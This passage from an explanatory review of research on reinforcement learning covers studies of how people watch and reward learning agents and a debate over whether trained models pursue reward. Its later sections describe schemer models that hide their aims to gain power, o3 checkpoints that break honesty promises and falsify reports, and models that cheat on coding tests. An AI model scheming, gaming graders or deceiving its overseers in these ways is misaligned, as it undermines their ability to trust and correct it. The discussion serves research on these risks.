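Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli ordered the mistakes roughly by frequency but did not count them, so their list cannot show whether these students understood training better than beginners do. It does show that people can train models themselves and still read too much into a training score. Someone making the same mistake would conclude from the CoinRun agent's high reward that it was trying to reach the coin. Knowing about overfitting would not be enough to prevent this, because the agent would also have scored well on new levels with the coin still at the far right. A student could therefore follow the textbook procedure correctly and still expect the agent to turn back for the coin.

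## Studies of people who watch or reward learning machines

Most people who answer surveys about AI have never watched a system learn. A few researchers have shown people videos of simulated robots in training, or asked people to train a simulated learner. Viewers readily saw goals and plans in the robots, but some thought a robot that was still trying things out wasn't learning anything. People who trained a learner mostly used rewards to tell it that it had done the right thing, which worked badly when the learner only maximized reward.

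### What viewers saw in a learning robot

For *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues first interviewed nine people, five of them students who already knew something about reinforcement learning. The nine watched a small figure learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The figure learned through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each possible move from each tile.

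The interviews produced 264 remarks, and 127 fell under four themes: the agent's goals (23), its knowledge (36), its decisions (50) and how it learned (18). One viewer said, "It is trying to avoid the ice." Another said that the figure knew which tiles to avoid "because he memorized it", which is fairly accurate, since the stored numbers are a record of past results. A third imagined it ruling out the first two rows and wondering about the next. The Q-learning program looks up the numbers for the current tile and usually picks the move with the highest number, without any such thinking about rows.

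The human-looking figure may have encouraged such remarks, and so may the interviewers' questions about what was going on in the agent's "brain". Hilpert and colleagues used plainer robots in a second study, with 34 people recruited online. A cleaning robot crossed a room of 64 tiles, earning reward for cleaning up dirt and reaching the exit while avoiding vases. A robot arm learned to push a box of medicine across a table into a patient's reach. Its reward depended on how close the box was to the target, with a large bonus for delivery.

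Each person watched three films of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. The researchers divided the 816 written answers, four per person for each film, into 1,105 statements and found the same four themes.

| Theme | What viewers wrote about the robots |
|---|---|
| Goals | They want to finish the task, to be quick, accurate or safe, or to explore the room; or they have no goal |
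| Knowledge | They know what the task is, how to move or where things are; or they know too little |
| Decisions | They act at random, repeat what worked before or plan for a result; or they make no decisions |
| Learning | They learn by exploring, from feedback or by reasoning; or they do not learn |

Some viewers mentioned goals that were not in the reward. One interviewee thought the figure wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". In the second study, one viewer wrote that the arm was trying to "safely place it across the table for the patient." Neither reward formula included safety, and the patient existed only in the story viewers had read.

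Such remarks can still be partly true. A figure that falls into a hole never reaches the exit, and a box that slides off the table brings no bonus, so training favours careful movement in both tasks. "The arm moves carefully because careful attempts earned more reward" would correctly explain the behaviour by selection, but "It wants to keep the patient safe" would be wrong because the program had no information about a patient.

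Only eight answers named machine learning or reinforcement learning, but many viewers described the process in everyday words, such as "trial and error" or "Via positive and negative feedback". These answers are weak evidence of what the public knows, because everyone had just read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and an explanation of each robot's rewards. The questions also steered people towards the four themes, though not completely. One viewer wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind."

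The study did not test whether people mistake the training objective for the robot's own goal. Both robots ended up doing what their rewards were meant to encourage, so viewers would have given much the same answer whether they described the objective or the behaviour.

### How a robot can learn before it visibly improves

On average, viewers judged the robots' progress well. Their ratings rose over the course of training, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later. But *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reexamined the same 816 answers and found many that underestimated the learning.

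Hilpert and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake. Some viewers took exploration for aimlessness or a failure to learn ("The robot is not learning here at all"). Others accepted that the robot was learning but missed gradual improvement. One of them thought it had lost its knowledge because it made another error on its third attempt. A third group thought the robot had its priorities wrong or learned less effectively than it did. They write that observers often made these mistakes, but they give no counts.

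Several of the quoted remarks are partly right. When Q-learning starts, the numbers for all moves are usually equal, so the program chooses at random. Later it still makes an occasional random move, which may reveal a better route. A viewer who says that the robot moves randomly may therefore be describing its actions correctly, and is wrong only to conclude that it isn't learning. Another viewer's remark that the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works" is a reasonable summary of trial and error, as long as whatever works also becomes more likely next time.

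The films also left out most of the practice. The cleaning robot made 10,000 attempts in training, and the researchers filmed only the versions they saved every 500 attempts. The learning took place between the attempts that viewers saw, which made it easier to miss.

A simplified example shows why early learning can be invisible even to somebody who sees every attempt. Suppose that tiles A, B and C lead in that order to the exit, and that only reaching the exit earns a reward, of 1. All the stored numbers start at 0. After each move, the program updates that move's number as follows:

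new number = old number + 0.1 × (reward + 0.95 × best number on the next tile − old number).

The values 0.1 and 0.95 come from a simulation of the cleaning task by Hilpert and colleagues. The table shows the numbers for moving towards the exit after the robot has walked the whole route once, twice and three times.

| Times the robot has walked the route | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
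| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0266 | 0.271 |

The first success changes only the number for C, the tile next to the exit. On the second, moving from B to C still earns no reward, but C's number is now 0.1, so B's rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. A's number doesn't change until the third success, so before then a robot on A chooses its direction as randomly as it did at the start, even though the program has already learned something about B and C.

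The simulated room had 64 tiles, two dirt patches and several vases, so the useful numbers had much farther to spread. Hilpert and colleagues tracked the size of the difference in brackets, which measures how far each result was from the program's estimate. Large differences appeared during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect reward visibly faster. The largest differences then moved back from the exit towards the start. The robot's numbers kept changing for a while after it had settled on a route.

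The researchers propose that robots display this measure as a signal called "Insight", so that a human teacher can tell when something is changing inside the robot. They have not yet tested whether it helps people. A high reading does not always mean the robot is about to improve. In the simulation, broken vases produced the highest average readings because the robot learned to avoid vases and so rarely had a chance to correct its estimates of them. If the rewards were random, the readings would stay high forever, even though there would be nothing to learn.

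Viewers can therefore see too much purpose in the robot and too little optimization in the process that changes it. They may think that the arm cares about the patient, or that its early fumbling achieves nothing. Both mistakes are natural if one judges the robot as one would a person, whose careful movements suggest concern and whose repeated failures suggest that practice isn't helping. Students who think that beetles turn brown because they need to hide make a similar pair of mistakes.

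This evidence is suggestive at best. The two studies included only 43 people, and 26 of the 34 in the larger one were men. Hilpert and colleagues also say that future work could check whether different researchers sort the same answers the same way.

### Reward as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, distinguish two assumptions a teacher might make about how a learner will respond to a reward. A teacher who treats reward as reinforcement expects a dog that gets a biscuit to do whatever brings more biscuits, while one who treats it as communication expects the dog to understand that its last action was correct.

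Both assumptions lead to the same teaching when the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever. To tell them apart, Ho and colleagues designed a task with several steps. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The teacher wants it to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and to stay out of the garden, which fills the other four tiles. After each move, the teacher can give a shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (+0.5) or treats (+1).

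Suppose the teacher praises every step towards the house, scolds the dog for walking in the garden, praises it for coming out, and gives it treats for entering the house. The dog could then go round in a loop.

| Move | Response | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | Praise | 0.5 |
| Up the path | Praise | 1.0 |
| Right along the path | Praise | 1.5 |
| Down into the garden | Scolding | 1.0 |
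| Down through the garden | Scolding | 0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | Praise | 1.0 |

After six moves, the dog is back where it started with 1 point, and it can go round again. Walking straight home earns 2.5 points but ends the lesson. Three loops earn 3 points, and the dog still hasn't gone home. Limiting the number of moves does not solve the problem, because with ten moves the dog can earn 3.5 points by going round once and then walking home.

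A shorter loop is even more tempting. If the teacher ignores backward steps, the dog can walk back and forth on the path and earn 0.5 points every second move. Suppose that it is standing next to the house, and that each reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one move earlier. Entering the house is worth 1. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + 0.9⁵ × 0.5 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37.

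A learner that maximises reward will therefore turn around at the door. The teacher could prevent this by scolding each backward step as strongly as she praises a forward one, or by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house. A learner that takes praise as a message needs neither change, because it learns from the original responses that up, up, right and right are the correct moves, and it goes home.

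### What teachers did

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Thirty-six of them gave responses that contained at least one loop a dog would want to repeat, judging by what the same people said dogs like. The six-step loop earned the dog 1.20 points on average. In an earlier report on this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found that only one of the 39 gave the pattern of rewards that a reward-maximising learner would need.

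About 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, including steps away from the house, which neither theory predicts. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

The scale mixed shocks and treats, which look like reinforcement, with scolding and praise, which look like messages, and this might have confused people. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could give only physical responses, such as a shock or a rub, and half could only scold or praise. Loops appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

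The next experiments used one dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. Teachers reduced their praise as the dog improved, but they kept rewarding correct steps along the path. When the dog walked the six-step loop after two perfect days, it still earned 0.67 points on average. After seven perfect days, the average was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. This gradual reduction weakens the case for a persistent six-step loop, though shorter loops could remain.

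All 37 teachers in the first of these experiments thought the dog was at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, although nothing they did could affect it. They made this mistake even though they tracked its ability very closely from day to day (an average correlation of 0.95). They tracked its improvement less well (0.44).

In the last three experiments, the learner did respond to feedback. Each experiment had 180 teachers, and each teacher trained one of six programs for ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two treated it as a message about which moves were correct. In two experiments the learner looked like a dog, and in the third it looked like a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

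Teachers kept every kind of learner on the path, but they were much better at getting the message learners to the end of it. Reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise along the way without finishing. They were able to learn the task, since simulated teachers who saved their large reward for the house could train all six programs. But the human teachers did not give less praise for partial progress when a learner exploited it. In one experiment, they gave slightly more to programs that planned ahead, which were especially good at exploiting loops.

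### Message or short-sighted reward?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. Their results are strong evidence that teachers do not plan for a learner that seeks the highest total reward. They are weaker evidence that teachers think of reward as a message, because teachers may simply be thinking about its immediate effect. For example, a learner that likes treats but never looks ahead has no reason to turn around at the door, since going in earns a treat and stepping back earns nothing.

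Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, compared learners that differ in this respect. They recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog began next to the door, and the teacher had to teach it to walk right from every tile. This required luring the dog away from the door and then reversing that lesson. An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average, and people had up to 40.

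Everyone could see the dog's stored numbers on a display called a brain scanner. Half could also preview how a reward would change the numbers before giving it.

| Type of learner | Trained successfully, with preview | Trained successfully, without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores future reward | 51% | 47% |
| Counts reward one step later at 10% | 47% | 47% |
| Counts reward one step later at 45% | 37% | 35% |
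| Counts reward one step later at 90% | 22% | 25% |
| Treats reward as a message and adds up responses | 30% | 33% |
| Treats reward as a message and averages responses | 27% | 26% |

As in the earlier experiments, people did badly with far-sighted learners. But they also did fairly badly with the message learners, and did best with a learner that optimized for immediate reward.

This does not refute the message theory, because the learners also differed in how quickly they could unlearn a lesson. Suppose a teacher praises the dog twice for going left from a tile and then scolds it once for doing so. The learner that adds up responses ends with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it still favours going left. The learner that ignores future reward replaces 90% of its old number at each update. Its number goes from 0.45 to 0.495 and then to −0.40, so one scolding reverses the lesson. This was a large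 advantage in a task that required teachers to undo what they had just taught.

Chuang and colleagues show that the message learner that averages responses is mathematically the same as Q-learning that ignores future reward, except in how quickly it updates. We therefore cannot fully tell from teachers' behaviour in these tasks whether they imagine a learner that understands messages or one that ignores future reward.

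Two other findings favour the message theory. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 35 of the 39 teachers said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response. They evidently thought that dogs could weigh several responses together, although enjoying a series of rewards is different from planning to get one. In experiments described in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that carried a message but caused no loss to work as well as one that caused a loss. That expectation makes little sense if punishment works only by being unpleasant.

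On either reading, teachers underestimated optimization. They considered whether each move deserved praise but not how the praise would add up over a whole route. The preview made successful training slightly quicker but did not raise the success rate, so showing people the effect of a single update may not help them foresee the combined effect of many.

### From virtual dogs to language models

Ho and colleagues never told their teachers that the learner was an AI system. Somebody who expects a dog or a child to understand praise might not expect the same of a computer program. But Ho and colleagues point out that reward loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. A person who knows that a program maximises reward may still miss some of the ways it can do so.

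A similar loop could arise in training a language model to write software. Suppose a scoring program awards a point whenever a failing test starts to pass and deducts nothing when a passing test starts to fail. The developers intend the points to reward progress, but the model could earn more by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code than by finishing the job. Scoring only the finished program would remove this loop.

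Most people who help train language models do not give points after every step. They may compare complete answers instead, and none of these experiments tested whether such raters treat their choices as messages. The films have a similar limit. Viewers attributed goals even to a cone-shaped cleaning robot that could not speak, but researchers would have to show people a language model at different stages of its training to learn what they see in a chatbot.

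## What AI researchers know and dispute about how training shapes goals

AI experts rarely think that programmers write a chatbot's habits by hand, but they disagree about what goals training produces. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the risks of advanced AI. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal.

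According to Field's abstract, 21% "had heard of" the term, but the actual share was higher. In the results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Excluding them and the 21% leaves about 16% who knew a little about it.

Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. People who already cared about the risks of AI may have been more likely to reply. The table shows how many respondents did not know each term or had only heard of it.

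| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples | 43% |
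| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Not knowing a term is weak evidence of misunderstanding a process. Most people who train models use some form of empirical risk minimization, yet 43% of these experts were unfamiliar with the name. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent will do once it has a goal, so someone could understand how training changes a network without knowing the term. The physical scientists who judged statements about ferns and mites under time pressure faced a similar mismatch between the test and their expertise.

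About 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so some of those unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence" must have agreed with something close to the idea.

One of Field's statements does concern learned goals. About 37% agreed that future AI systems will be "tools without their own goals or drives". The figure was 29% among people who knew instrumental convergence well and 41% among the rest, but the first group contained only about two dozen people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Field suspects that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they have not read the research, but being worried could also lead people to read more of it. When Field had the experts read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, their opinions hardly changed.

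### Turner's argument about reward

People who know the mathematics of training disagree about what it does. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained by reinforcement learning will probably not make reward its main goal. The training software uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the model doesn't have to receive or enjoy it. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

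Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that triggers an update, making the robot more likely to reach for rubbish when it sees some. If the robot later found out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would then collect less rubbish.

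The essay at first described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. Turner later corrected this because it is not true of these methods in general. His revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Turner argues that training can favour whatever earns the most reward without producing a system that seeks reward, and cites evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but a squirrel buries nuts without any notion of descendants. Evolution is an imperfect guide to AI training, as the argument over contraception showed, but one counterexample is enough to refute the rule that selecting for something always produces a system that wants it.

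One counterexample can't show that the rule usually fails, however, and squirrels differ from language models in what they understand. A squirrel could not have pursued reproductive success as such, because it has no concept of it. A language model has already read about reward and reinforcement learning, and a great deal about honesty, before it receives its first reward. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes this point about pretraining and argues that models are more likely to acquire motives built on human concepts if they understand those concepts early. Early knowledge could therefore encourage a model to seek reward or to be honest.

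Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In CoinRun, the 2021 case of goal misgeneralization, the reward always came at the right-hand end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia-detection system that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

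The CoinRun experiment could not show whether a system might come to pursue reward itself, because the agent saw only the game and had no way to learn that anyone was scoring it.

### Replies to Turner

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, provided the learner tries every action often enough. These proofs appear to contradict Turner, but they don't cover a learner that leaves some actions untried. Turner compares such a learner to somebody who has never taken cocaine, who does not become an addict merely because the drug would be rewarding. A robot could not meet the proofs' condition in practice, because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

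*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports another reply, from the writer Gwern, that Turner's claim is wrong for many algorithms. The cleaning robot described earlier is a good example, since it is reasonable to say that a Q-learning program chooses moves for the reward it expects. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Language models usually learn by such methods, so Gwern's reply narrows Turner's claim but doesn't refute it for chatbots.

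Turner had also described how a system could come to seek reward. Someone who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before taking a bite may become more likely to act on such thoughts, because the reward strengthens them too. The same could happen to a system that already reasons about reward. Turner acknowledged that varied training might encourage this, since thinking about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. He left open what happens when the system starts as a pretrained language model. More recent research has concentrated on these two cases.

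### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) bring the competing views together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model's behaviour as the result of many internal patterns that can gain or lose influence. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. Other factors, such as what the model learned in pretraining, also affect how likely it is to end up with a given pattern.

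Some researchers give the example of a model that learns to write software. It earns reward for passing tests and for high ratings from a second model. If 5% of the tests are faulty, passing those tests requires code the developers would not want. A model that does only what the developers intend will then pass at most 95% of the tests, while models with other motives can pass them all.

| What the model seeks | In training | After release |
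|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | Loses reward on faulty tests | Does what they intend |
| Reward | Passes every test and pleases the rater | Probably goes on doing what would score well |
| Power for some later purpose | Does the same, so that developers will release it | Tries to gain power |
| Several narrower things, such as passing tests | Does the same, with different motives for different tasks | Depends on the motives |

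Mallen and Shlegeris call a model in the third row a schemer. It could have almost any long-term goal, because being released with its motives intact would help it achieve most such goals. Turner expects the kind of model in the last row, which has a collection of motives that each fit some part of training. Since the last three kinds of model can all earn full reward, developers cannot tell from reward alone which one they have.

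Developers might also look for differences by credibly offering a model a high reward for something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, while a schemer might refuse to avoid suspicion. If developers discard the models that accept, they remove reward-seekers but may favour schemers that hide their aims well.

Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons to expect training to favour general motives, such as reward-seeking, over a collection of narrow ones. A reward-seeking model can apply the same motive to a new task, while a model with separate motives for familiar tasks would have none that fits. Language models similarly learn general patterns of grammar instead of memorising every text. But a few narrow motives might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of score. Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward, and many current models probably finish it without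 ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the argument to goals similar to reward-seeking, such as trying to be the kind of model that training preserves. Reward-seeking seems plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no roundabout reasoning, but the same is true of these other goals. So someone can accept the selection argument without expecting reward itself to be the goal.

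The behavioral selection model has limits that its makers acknowledge. One is that the order of events in training may matter a great deal. If an AI gets caught cheating early on, it may stop trying and so never discover a subtler way to cheat that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the original left out an important possibility, that an advanced AI might reflect on its own motives and change them. Natural selection and the CoinRun agent provide little guidance about that.

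### Separating the grader from the developers

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested whether real models follow the grader, meaning whatever process scores their output. A model whose goal is to please the grader and one whose goal is to do as its developers intend will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers separated the two goals by changing what models believed, much as moving the coin separated it from the end of the level.

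Researchers generated thousands of invented documents, including style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained a model on them. In one set of documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In another set, the preferences were reversed. The tests used the programming language Python, where both kinds of mark mean the same thing, so neither choice is better. The documents described only what users and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate a described AI.

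The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the two. If the first copy used single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-percentage-point difference would show a tendency to side with the grader. If the model sided with users, the difference would go the other way.

The design depends on giving users the opposite preference to the grader's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. A model that switched to single quotation marks after reading that the grader liked them might therefore have been trying to please users.

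To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, it still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome an existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, but it means that a small lean towards the grader in another model is weak evidence that the model aims to please the grader.

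They then examined four checkpoints, versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

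Quotation marks are trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

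| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that wanted the task finished therefore changed little, but documents describing a grader that wanted honesty led it to keep its promise in most cases, even though they also described the company's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

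Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents or remembering them while working, and found that this did not account for the results. Choices between users and leadership changed only slightly, which supports their finding, since better memory should have made every preference affect choices more.

The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it predicts the grader will reward. It does not show that reward is the model's final goal, because the researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues reward for its own sake or for some other purpose. They also studied unfinished versions of one model from one training run, so the results are only weak evidence of how released chatbots behave.

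The size of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader on one point of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 leaned by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Cheating and attention to the grader may often develop together, but learning to cheat evidently does not always make a model follow the grader closely.

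These results are easier to reconcile with Turner's essay than its title suggests. Turner said that reward could become a goal if thoughts about reward led to rewarded actions, and some models now have such thoughts. According to Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit such reasoning. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 behaved differently and earned less reward in training when the company suppressed the model's internal representation of graders. If thinking about graders helps a model earn reward, training can strengthen the habit. Turner's prediction that reward would not be a primary motive may still be right for many models, but researchers now need to test it for each model separately.

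### Why a trait spreads in training

Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency at several points in training but did not establish what made it grow. Other researchers are trying to calculate which traits will spread.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows its method from population genetics. It covers a model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning, and gives a formula for how strongly one batch of training pushes a behaviour:

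push = learning constant × share of responses with the behaviour × their average advantage.

The advantage is how far a response scored above or below the average for its group. Suppose two behaviours each have an average advantage of 0.5, but one appears in 20% of responses and the other in 1%. The pushes are 0.1 and 0.005 times the constant, so the common behaviour gets a push twenty times as large. The report's developers found that the starting share and the advantage together predicted changes better than the starting share alone. The spread of brown beetles depended on the same two quantities.

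A trait can also spread even if the reward does not target it, as copying hints did in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. In a simpler simulation, they gave some actions a label that had no effect on the score. The label spread when it mostly went with good actions and declined when it mostly went with bad ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It divides the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

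*Physics of RL* (2026) makes a similar prediction from a simple mathematical model. As an invented example, suppose that in 1% of its attempts an AI model uses a trick that works only on that kind of task, and in 0.1% it works out what the grader rewards and does that. Both always succeed, and everything else fails. If developers run 100,000 attempts on one kind of task, the trick earns reward 1,000 times and reasoning about the grader 100 times. If they spread the same attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick earns reward only 10 times, but reasoning about the grader still earns it 100 times in total. If such reasoning were ten times rarer, developers would need ten times as many kinds of task to give it the same tenfold lead over each trick.

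But following instructions, the motive developers want, also works on all 100 kinds of task. Variety helps reward-seeking beat narrow tricks but gives it no obvious advantage over following instructions. Reward-seeking gains that advantage only when the grader rewards something the developers did not intend, such as passing a faulty test. The flaws Anthropic found in its computer-use environments suggest that such cases are common enough to matter. Even rare cases can have an effect, because a motive that does equally well everywhere else needs only a small advantage to spread.

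### When "the model wants reward" is a mistake

Someone who says that a model wants reward may misunderstand the mechanism, assuming that a system must want reward because training increases it, as if reward were a treat. Experts can make this mistake too. Turner writes, "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it," and thinks that many textbooks contain the same error.

The textbooks are weaker evidence than the confession. One survey of the field that Turner quotes describes the agent's job as finding a policy, or way of acting, that "maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement". This is a fair description of the purpose of training, and is wrong only if read as a description of the trained network's goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) examines a related idea, that every goal can be well described as maximising some reward signal,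 and calls it a dogma of the field. A person could accept this idea and still know that a trained network may not pursue its reward.

"The model wants reward" is often shorthand, like a biologist's remark that genes want to spread. An engineer may use it to mean that rewarded behaviour has become more common. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that researchers would do better science if their language matched how training works. An engineer would then describe which pattern gained influence and in what circumstances. This description is longer, but it makes it harder to slip from a claim about training to a claim about motives.

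The sentence can also be a serious claim about a particular model, and then it may be true. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivations" only to predict behaviour, and note that one could describe any behaviour in those terms. Højmark and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether a model acts differently when it has different beliefs about the grader. Researchers can answer that without agreeing on what it means for a machine to want something.

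To find out which of these a researcher meant, a listener could ask what the model would do if its grader and its developers disagreed. A researcher who replies that it must side with the grader, because training maximises reward, has misunderstood the mechanism. One who was using shorthand would probably say that they had not meant to predict anything about such a case. One who was making a claim about the model itself would want to know how it was trained, how often its graders were wrong, and what it had learned about them.
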